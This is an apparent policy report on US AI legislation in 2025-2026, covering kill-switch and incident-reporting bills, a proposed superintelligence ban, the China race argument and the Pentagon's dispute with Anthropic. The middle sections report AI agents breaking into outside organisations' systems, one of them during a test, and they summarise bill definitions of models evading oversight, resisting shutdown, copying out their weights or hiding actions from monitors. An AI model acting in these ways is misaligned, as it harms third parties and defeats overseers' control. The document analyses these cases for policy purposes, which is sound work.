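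Their definition of a loss-of-control scenario is also very wide. It lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which is enough, including acting "contrary to its instruction" and operating beyond the scope the operators intended. A chatbot that writes four paragraphs when its user asks for three would qualify. Such a wide definition does little harm in a research programme, where testers can record small and large failures separately, but it would be a poor basis for a law that let officials shut a system down.

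The sponsors justified the programme mainly by risks to Americans. Their opening statement lists national security first, ahead of public safety, competitiveness, civil liberties and jobs. But they also asked officials to find out whether AI systems could "pose existential threats to humanity" and to prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". One sponsor was a Republican senator, and few in his party would normally consider nationalization. In June 2026, PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) still listed the bill as awaiting action by the Senate Commerce Committee.

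### The provision that became law

In March 2025 Senator Mike Rounds chaired the hearing at which Jim Mitre of RAND urged senators to plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI). In July Rounds introduced a bill to make the Pentagon set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". A similar text became section 1535 of the defence authorization act for 2026, which took effect on 18 December 2025. Members of Congress often attach other proposals to this annual act because it is almost certain to pass. This is perhaps the clearest case of a security warning followed by a law, although nobody has shown that Mitre's testimony was the reason.

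AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reprints the provision. The deputy defence secretary and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. Its tasks include:

- writing a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including AGI;
- forecasting how AI may develop, and what adversaries may do with it;
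- studying how commanders can keep oversight of AI, with controls that let people override it;
- preparing defences against adversaries' use of advanced AI.

The Pentagon had to establish the committee by 1 April 2026. A report is due to Congress by 31 January 2027, with a public version, and the committee ends on 31 December 2027.

Congress gave the committee no staff or money of its own. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) reviewed the defence act's AI provisions in *The NDAA* and found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the committee existed, though the law does not oblige the Pentagon to announce it. They thought it might meet only three or four times before its report is due, and that busy members might send junior staff. They quoted a January 2026 memo in which Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".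 A committee that took its lead from him would probably spend more time on adoption than on override controls.

In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Hegseth about the committee and asked for a staff briefing within 60 days. Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) reports that he wanted it to identify China's most influential people in AI, examine Chinese security practices and study what sabotage of advanced models might look like. These are reasonable questions for the Pentagon, but Congress had given the committee a broad brief that included human control of American systems, and the most visible follow-up, Banks's letter, returned the focus to China.

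Members tried the same route again in 2026. A House amendment proposed in June would direct the Pentagon to start an "AGI Preparedness Initiative". A House subcommittee also included a Pentagon system for reporting AI incidents and weaknesses in its draft of the next defence act, according to Brown's *New AI incident reporting program proposed for DoD*.

### The break-ins and the bills of summer 2026

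AI agents gained access to several outside organisations in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents used exposed logins to enter at least four other services on their way into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its records and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three companies since April. Meta also acknowledged an incident. According to Bernie Sanders, Australia's prime minister revealed in September that an OpenAI agent had got into the country's healthcare system.

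Two bills gained most from the attention, but both predate OpenAI's disclosure of its breach. Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had asked Beall about red lines, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) on 25 June. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, drafted the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) with Moran as co-sponsor, and the draft is dated 13 July. Neither text mentions any incident. The sponsors and their allies made the connection afterwards. When Lieu introduced his bill on 23 July, Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) linked it to the breach in the headline. A commentary on Lieu's website, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), cited the OpenAI and Anthropic cases in support of both bills.

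Rep. Nathaniel Moran argued that the United States had no formal way to learn when something went wrong with an advanced model (Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*). Under his bill, a developer would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department if a model tried to evade oversight, resist shutdown or copy its own weights out. The developer would also have to report theft of the weights and dangerous hacking or weapons capabilities. Near misses would count if only luck had prevented harm. If the danger was ongoing, the department would have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours of receiving the report.

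Reports would stay confidential. Agencies could use them to deal with a danger, but no government could use them to regulate or punish the developer. These protections should make companies more candid, but legislators could receive worrying reports for years without being able to use them as grounds for regulating the companies that sent them.

Moran's list also includes automated AI research. At the 2025 hearing, he agreed that China must not reach the point where AI builds its own successors. His bill would make an American developer report reaching much the same point, but would not require it to stop. The developer would have to report only if the model shows the ability "when unprompted" and the developer sees serious implications for security or public safety. The research that Claude does at Anthropic on people's instructions probably would not count.

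Lieu's bill would require companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such systems to be able to slow them down or switch them off. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so. Incidents include cases in which a system sabotages a shutdown, hides its actions from monitoring, pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, or causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage that nobody intended. A company could appeal within 48 hours but would have to obey the order in the meantime.

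The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately trying to provoke faults. Without this exclusion, every successful test could count as an emergency, and companies might test less. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concluded that an identical event would not appear to trigger the power. The department could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left their controlled environment, because Hugging Face had never agreed to be part of the test. The wording does not settle this, and an official dealing with an escaped system should not have to guess. Moran's reporting bill handles the problem better because it exempts behaviour only if a test set out to provoke it and it does not suggest similar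 behaviour in use.

A kill switch also works only while the developer still controls the computers. If a system has copied its weights to someone else's servers, switching off the original does not stop the copy.

The bill's supporters include the AI Policy Network, Beall's organisation. They could also argue that the powers the government already uses are awkward. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the department lifted the controls 18 days later. A law written for shutdowns would at least define the danger and let the company appeal.

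Lieu wanted Congress to pass his bill by the end of the year. Another bipartisan bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require audits and risk plans. Developers' duties would depend on their size. But Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) found no consensus in Congress on a federal framework for AI.

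### A pause at 10²⁵ operations and a permanent ban

Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, called for superintelligence to be illegal on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. He introduced his bill in the Senate on 23 September. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version the next day, with Yassamin Ansari of Arizona among its original backers.

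Sanders and Casar based their argument on the break-ins from the start. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, lists the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases and quotes messages that OpenAI's agents sent each other. It also cites the three companies' earlier promises to stop if their safeguards fell behind, and presents the bill as a way to hold them to those promises.

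The bill would pause work on large AI systems and permanently ban superintelligence. The pause would cover any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or release new ones, until the department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules.

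This threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of the one in the two earlier Senate bills. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each carrying out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach it in about 29 days. At $2 per chip per hour, that run would cost about $14 million and a run of 10²⁶ about $140 million, so Lieu's threshold of $100 million is much closer to the one in the older bills. GPT-4, released in 2023, was probably above 10²⁵. The pause would therefore apply to many companies besides the few leading ones, and it would stop a good deal of ordinary development along with the dangerous kind.

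One argument for a low limit is that fixed thresholds weaken as algorithms improve. Another is that a pause that spared slightly smaller models would encourage companies to build just below the line. The case for covering all modifications seems weaker, because unless the sponsors allow exceptions, a developer could not retrain a model already on sale to remove a dangerous fault. The length of the pause would also depend on how quickly a president chose to staff the department.

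The bill's definition of superintelligence has already changed. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Hawley and Blumenthal used similar phrasing, but they also required a system to act on its own for long periods and to be capable of changing itself in ways that might escape human control. Because the summary's definition lacks these conditions, a prosecutor might argue that it makes some models already on sale illegal. According to The Standard, the introduced bill sets a stricter test, that AI must surpass people in most fields, but also covers AI able to destroy or disempower humanity.

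A person who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Sanders and Casar also promise a "corporate death penalty". They compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which fits their view that superintelligence is too dangerous for anyone to own. But prosecutors can recognise a nuclear weapons programme much more easily than they can tell which training run will produce a system that surpasses people in most fields.

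The sponsors would address the objection that other countries would keep developing superintelligence by making it American policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence anywhere. Romney and his colleagues had wanted the United States to keep its advantage over foreign adversaries, whereas Sanders and Casar want it to give up one kind of advantage, superintelligence, and persuade all other countries to do the same.

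### Sanders's speech and the November elections

Sanders returned to the subject in a Senate speech on 2 December 2026, saying that "AI is a national emergency". The statement had no legal force, since only a president can formally declare one. He spoke first about jobs, privacy, children's mental health and democracy. He then described recent disruptions in air travel and banking and an outage of the National Security Agency's classified communications, though he did not say that AI had caused them. He ranked the danger to "the very future of the human race" above everything else.

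In the text NDTV Profit printed, Sanders supported this with many warnings from scientists and company staff. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, had put the chance of extinction within a few decades at 10–20%. Paul Christiano, whom Sanders introduced as a member of OpenAI's board, saw a "meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. The fear is hard to dismiss as a politician's exaggeration, because people inside the companies share it. But Sanders chose the people who were most worried, so his list does not show what experts in general believe.

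He admitted that the fears might prove misplaced, but said that he "would rather be safe than sorry". This is a fair argument for some precaution, but he said little about the downsides of a pause. His comparison with restaurants is also incomplete. Officials close a restaurant after its food has made people ill, whereas he wants to stop AI developers before the worst harm has happened. To justify that, he also needs to argue that nobody could repair the harm afterwards.

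Sanders told the Senate that opposition to AI had been a major issue in campaigns across the country in November, and that 46 of the 47 communities that voted on data centres had chosen to halt or limit them. Even if his figures are right, they are weak evidence of support for his ban, because people also oppose data centres for their noise and their use of water and electricity. Sanders had himself linked data centres to AI safety in March 2026, in a bill to stop their construction until Congress had passed laws on AI safety.

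After the elections, Ansari wrote that a pause and a ban should be at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1". All the bills from 2025 and 2026 expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Sanders plans to do so that month, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*. Trump will still be president, and his June order ruled out mandatory licences for new models. If he vetoed a pause, its supporters would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override the veto.

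### Security language and binding law

National-security arguments have led Congress to place more binding rules on the government than on AI companies. The defence act for 2026 creates the steering committee and bans certain foreign AI products, such as DeepSeek's, from government use. The June controls on Anthropic did bind a developer, but they were imposed under an older export law and set no safety standard. Binding rules specifically for developers have come from states such as California and New York.

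Security language can produce strong bills. Romney's, which made no appeal to humanity, would have let officials forbid a release and send people to prison. Such language has more effect on the stage at which a law applies than on its strength. A terrorist cannot use a model that its developer keeps locked away, so a bill about misuse can concentrate on release and on protection against theft. If the system itself may be the danger, a law has to cover training and testing as well. Sanders and Casar's bill covers both, while Lieu's has an exclusion for testing.

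Sanders and Casar's bill relies most on the appeal to humanity, but the two sponsors described what was at stake differently. Sanders said that "the future of humanity" could not be left to a handful of technology companies, while Casar warned of a risk to "the security, freedom, and lives of Americans". Either argument could support a ban in the United States, but Sanders's gives other countries a better reason to join one.

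None of the ban's named sponsors is a Republican, though Hawley, Moran and Obernolte all put their names to weaker bills. Republicans are more likely to object to the pause, the new department, or Sanders's attacks on "Big Tech oligarchs" than to the word "humanity", which also appears in Hawley's bill.

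## The race with China as an argument against regulation

Many opponents of binding rules for AI companies argue that such rules would help China, and in 2025 this argument shaped federal policy. On 23 January, three days after repealing President Biden's order on AI, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's global dominance in AI and required his advisers to write a plan for doing so. They published the plan in July, after a speech by the vice-president in Paris and a public consultation in which AI companies said what they wanted.

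### Vance's speech in Paris

Vice-President JD Vance presented the administration's view to foreign leaders on 11 February 2025, at the summit whose declaration the United States and Britain refused to sign. He said he had come to talk about the opportunities of AI, not its safety. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, quotes Vance's warning that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Abiri also quotes his warning that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services, capture foreign data and spread propaganda. Vance cautioned European allies against partnering with such regimes.

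The warning about hostile regimes makes the warning about regulation sound more serious. A rule that slows an AI company normally costs money, but it looks like a danger to the country if an enemy is close behind. Yet rules could reduce theft and propaganda, for example by requiring laboratories to guard their models or companies to label synthetic video.

### What the companies and a safety group asked for

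The president's science office invited comments on the plan until mid-March and received more than 10,000, according to the White House (2025). Just Security lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several think tanks among those who replied.

OpenAI (2025) appealed most directly to competition with China. It said the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and cited DeepSeek's R1 model as evidence that America's lead was narrowing, though it rated R1 as no better than several American models. It counted American states' AI laws among China's advantages because officials could enforce them more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would share what they learned about risks and let federal agencies test their models. In return, they would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to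 government contracts, and protection from state rules on the security of the most advanced models. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that only Congress could override state laws.

OpenAI supported this request by counting 781 AI bills that state legislators had proposed that year. It did not estimate how much delay these bills would cause, and any that failed to pass would cause none. It gave California's SB 1047 as an example of a troublesome state rule, but the governor had vetoed that bill the previous September.

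Google also wanted Congress to override state laws on the most advanced models. In the passages Abiri quotes, it wrote of a "global AI competition" without naming China, and complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". It thought a single national framework could focus on protecting national security.

Anthropic (2025) drew a different conclusion from the rivalry with China. It expected AI with the intellectual abilities of a Nobel Prize winner by late 2026 or 2027, and wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, build classified computing facilities for testing, and stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China. It reported that its newest model had improved at parts of biological weapons work, and that DeepSeek's R1 answered most questions about such weapons even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. Anthropic wrote that if evidence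 showed critical risks to national security, developers like itself "should be required" to test for them.

Abiri groups Anthropic with the companies seeking relief from rules and quotes its call to eliminate "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment". This is unfair because Anthropic's sentence continues "at the federal agencies" and concerns the government's own use of AI. However, Anthropic did endorse American "dominance" and ask for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027.

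The safety groups also wrote in the administration's terms. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) asked it to use the AI Safety Institute "to protect national security" by reporting regularly on how AI advances changed the risks and by testing foreign models. The Center for AI Policy's *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) began by strongly agreeing that the United States could "solidify its position as the leader in AI", then warned that today's AI was "fundamentally insecure and unreliable". This was a sensible way to get the administration to listen, but it meant that groups worried about the race did not dispute the goal of American leadership in AI.

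### What went into the Action Plan

The White House's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, opens with a quotation from Trump calling the achievement of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national-security imperative.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan treated regulation mainly as an obstacle. It called for steering federal AI funding away from states with "burdensome" rules. Route Fifty's *Trump's AI Action Plan targets states with 'burdensome' regulations* (2025) notes that the plan also asked the Federal Communications Commission to check whether state AI laws interfered with its work. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, was to review investigations it had begun under Biden. It was also to reopen or set aside existing orders that "unduly burden AI innovation", an instruction the law firm Goodwin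 (2025) describes as a marked departure from practice.

The same document, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, contained real gains for safety research. The headings on its website include investment in "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs" and an "AI Evaluations Ecosystem". Interpretability is the study of how a model arrives at its answers. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes an admission that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are poorly understood. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) also lists national-security assessments and biosecurity measures.

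According to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, officials justified the research on control by citing the difficulty of using unpredictable systems in high-stakes national-security work. The research can help both a commander who wants a reliable weapon and a scientist who fears losing control of a system, so the narrow motive matters less than it otherwise would. But Insurance Journal criticized the failure to address AGI or superintelligence, which may be the hardest systems to control.

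| Request | Who made it | Result in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | Partly met, through pressure on state funding |
| Federal tests for national-security risks | OpenAI, Anthropic, Americans for Responsible Innovation | Included, on a voluntary basis |
| Tests of foreign models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Americans for Responsible Innovation | Included |
| Faster permits for data centres and power, faster government use of AI | OpenAI, Anthropic | Included |
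| Stricter controls on chip exports | Anthropic | Less than Anthropic wanted |
| Compulsory tests if evidence shows critical risks | Anthropic | Absent |

A match between a request and the plan does not prove that the request shaped the plan, especially when several organisations asked for the same thing. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's submission, but that strict export controls and standards for openness about AI development were still needed. Competition and security arguments had helped to win tests that the government could run with a company's consent, but no new legal duty for developers.

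Although the Action Plan was about winning a race, its provisions on testing helped keep pre-release testing going. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the May 2026 testing agreements were with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and that the government had renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Action Plan.

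### Attempts to override state laws

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that without the moratorium the United States would lose to China. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without "European-style regulations".

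Senators then tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, but on 1 July they voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill. According to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, defenders of states' rights and campaigners for children's safety online had argued that the moratorium would harm consumers. Trump signed the budget law without it on 4 July. The vote counts against Abiri's claim that linking AI leadership to national security creates a "nearly irresistible" argument against regulation, at least when parents and state governments are on the other side.

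Three weeks later, the Action Plan revived part of the idea without a vote in Congress. According to TechTarget, the White House budget office would work with agencies to limit funding if a state's AI rules might "hinder the effectiveness of that funding or award". The plan also promised not to interfere with "prudent laws" that were not unduly restrictive, but it did not say which laws were prudent and which were unduly restrictive. Grace Gedye of the non-profit Consumer Reports objected that states could not tell which funds were at stake. This vagueness can discourage a legislature from passing a law even if no agency withholds a grant.

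In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot cancel a state law by himself, so overturning these laws still depended on judges, or on Congress changing its mind.

By June 2026, some of the people who wanted to override state AI laws were also proposing similar rules at the federal level. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a blueprint that a leading AI developer published the day after Trump signed his order on early access to models. The developer's plan, which it called "reverse federalism", was for Congress to adopt the main provisions of recent and pending laws in California, New York and Illinois, and then bar states from making their own. In the same period, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan offered a draft called the Great American AI Act. Cybersecurity Dive reports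 that the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish assessments of their models' risks and hire licensed outside auditors.

This differs greatly from the 2025 moratorium, which would have removed state rules without replacing them. A federal law that copied the state laws would do the public little harm at first and would spare companies from following several versions of the same rule. The harm would come later, if a new danger appeared and states could no longer respond. States have often acted before Congress, so a federal minimum that they could exceed would be safer than a federal maximum.

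Congress had still not agreed on a framework in July 2026, Roll Call reported. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The race argument had delayed federal rules and threatened state ones but had not removed the laws that bind developers in the largest states.

### Abiri's three premises

Abiri accepts that AI is a matter of national security but disputes that deregulation makes a country more secure, a belief he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters hold that every month gained by moving faster does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight, so a country should win the race first and regulate afterwards. Abiri argues that this view depends on three assumptions and that all three are false.

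Abiri argues that rivals catch up within months, contrary to the assumption that a short burst of speed produces a lasting lead. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI and $109 billion in private investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Knowledge spreads as computing becomes cheaper, companies publish their models and researchers change jobs.

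These figures are useful, but they predate most of the models that governments worried about in 2026. Some of the narrowing may also come from the tests themselves, because an exam can't show which model is better once the best ones approach full marks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the American advantage fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year.

The race argument depends on rules slowing developers down enough to matter, and Abiri gives examples of regulation that did not slow companies down. In Britain, a scheme that let financial firms test products under a regulator's supervision cut authorisation time by 40%. After a 1992 American law charged drug companies fees to pay for faster reviews, the typical review time for a new drug eventually fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. These cases show that good regulators are faster than bad ones, but not that a regulated company is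 as fast as an unregulated one. Abiri also concedes that American banking rules after the 2008 crisis added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs.

Abiri's evidence from China is more relevant, though it supports both sides. China has required security assessments of generative AI since 2023, so the Chinese companies competing with American ones are already regulated. But the first assessment held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months, which is the kind of delay American companies fear. Abiri adds that most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once officials had standardised the paperwork. The rules probably slowed Chinese companies, but most of the delay may have come from poor administration at the start.

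The premise he cares about most is that being first adds more security than haste removes. He tests it over three periods taken from the Senate testimony of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in July 2023.

### Less secure over three periods

- Near term, about a year. Cheap models let a small group make fake video and fraudulent emails on a scale that once required an intelligence service. Proposed defences include labels that record where an image came from, audits of the algorithms that spread it, and liability for platforms that ignore foreseeable harm. Companies promised some of these measures but introduced them patchily. A government that declines to require them leaves deception cheap for its enemies.
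- Medium term, one to three years. AI may help many more people to make biological weapons. Laboratories that sell DNA can screen their orders, and developers can test models before release, but somebody needs the legal power to insist on it. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, nobody can recall them.
- Long term, more than three years. A race for AGI rewards whoever deploys it before learning to control it. A misaligned system in charge of cyber defence might attack any network that it judged hostile, and might resist attempts to switch it off. A rival could also steal the weights and lose control of its own copy.

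Abiri argues that in each period, a country that drops its rules gains a brief advantage but faces a lasting danger. He calls the result "mutually assured deregulation" because China is similarly tempted to deregulate. In 2023, Chinese regulators dropped a plan to license all generative AI, partly to support the industry, but kept strict controls on content.

The long term, counted from Amodei's testimony, began in July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The breach supports Abiri's point that companies can lose control of a system well before anyone wins a race, but it does not show that an American rule would have prevented the breach.

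Abiri also answers arguments for reaching AGI quickly. One is that democracies must build it first so that it reflects their values. He replies that being first does not guarantee control, because others can steal or copy a model and remove its safeguards. Another is that alignment researchers need the newest models, which rules might delay. He replies that researchers with full access to existing models struggle to correct deception in them, and that biologists made great progress after agreeing on strict safety rules for genetic engineering at Asilomar, California, in 1975.

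The third argument, from Nick Bostrom, is that a leader in AI may gain advantages that keep growing, while everyone benefits from safety research no matter who pays for it. A country that slows down would therefore be the only one to lose by it. Abiri responds by citing the treaty on chemical weapons, which stigmatised the weapons but let research on defences continue. This is his weakest answer, because a treaty also restrains rivals, whereas the American dispute is about rules that would bind only companies doing business in the United States.

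### The cost of delay if a rival leads

The case for speed has some force. Amodei himself, in the testimony that Abiri borrows from, said that an American pause would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". If China had a model that could find unknown flaws in American power stations, American rules would not stop China from using it, and the stations' defenders would need a model just as good. A lead can also give a country time to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped.

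How much a delay matters depends on its length and the size of the American lead, neither of which either side has measured well. A safety rule that held up each American model by one month would leave 11 months of a 12-month lead, but none of a one-month lead. OpenAI and Abiri both think the lead is short, but they disagree about whether a short lead can become decisive. OpenAI concludes that every month is precious, while Abiri concludes that a month's lead is not worth much.

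Researchers could help settle this by measuring how many months Chinese developers take to match each American advance, using private tests that no model has trained on. If that interval grows as AI systems do more AI research, small leads are compounding and speed matters more than Abiri thinks. If it stays short, he is largely right. It would also help to know how much of China's progress depends on copying or stealing American models. If much of it does, a rule that makes laboratories guard their model weights protects the lead even if it slows their work slightly.

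Evidence on the burden of rules should be easier to collect. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, has applied since January 2026. Investigators could ask each company how many days of work the law required and whether it postponed any release. They should count time spent waiting for permission separately, because Baidu's delay came from an assessment before release, and SB 53 has no such step.

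Until somebody collects these figures, legislators would do better to judge each rule separately than to argue about regulation in general. Reporting an accident hardly delays the next model, however close China is. A licence with no deadline for a decision could delay it by months, and supporters of such a licence should have to show that the danger justifies the wait.

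## The Pentagon, Anthropic and limits on military use

In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic, an American company, a risk to national security because it would not let the military use its AI model, Claude, for every lawful purpose. Officials had previously applied the national-security framing to foreign powers, criminals and AI systems that escape human control. This time they applied it to a supplier's limits on the use of its product, which Anthropic defended partly on safety grounds.

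### What the contract allowed

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic later built a version for them called Claude Gov. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Pentagon officials had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after vetting it for 18 months. The fullest public account of the terms is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on both sides' documents.

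Claude Gov had fewer restrictions than the commercial model. Officials could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and to carry out offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. The policy had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting a machine decide whom to kill.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and could not see how the department used Claude Gov. A monitor inside the system gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

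### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing officials and contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his staff to put such a clause in every contract for AI services. He gave the order in a section of a memo titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

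Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He said the company's proposals were based on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

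Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

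A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that military contractors must end all business with it. According to the judge's March ruling, reprinted in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, these orders would have barred the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design a website, and barred a company whose customer-service chatbot ran on Claude from being a defence contractor.

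### Two designations, two rulings

On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the wider ban that month. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that three judges of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation, though they thought Anthropic was likely to "suffer some irreparable harm". The two courts' final rulings also differed.

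| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court and date | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
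| Failure to give Anthropic a proper hearing first | Unlawful | Harmless error |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force |

Lin found little evidence of danger. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo written after two of the three measures it was meant to justify. The government first claimed that Anthropic could get into its models through a back door after delivery, but later dropped the claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its only remaining argument was a loss of trust, which officials blamed on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also pointed out that the secretary had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply him, which he would have been unlikely to do if he feared sabotage. After the designation, the department kept negotiating and told Anthropic "we are very close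 here".

The D.C. Circuit majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. Officials feared deaths if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that the majority thought the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain operations even if the company never touched the model again.

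This evidence is thin for such a serious label. The refusals in the California record involved staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei said in his February statement that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations", which is hard to reconcile with the government's account of a possible operation.

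The majority's point about training is sounder, because a developer does shape what a model will refuse. But the clause Hegseth demanded would not have changed the training. If Anthropic had signed, the department would apparently have kept the same model, with the same tendency to refuse. The point also applies to every other developer, since they all train their models.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the second law also required malicious intent, which nobody had shown. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that the ruling may let officials use a power associated with hostile suppliers against American companies whose restrictions interfere with operations.

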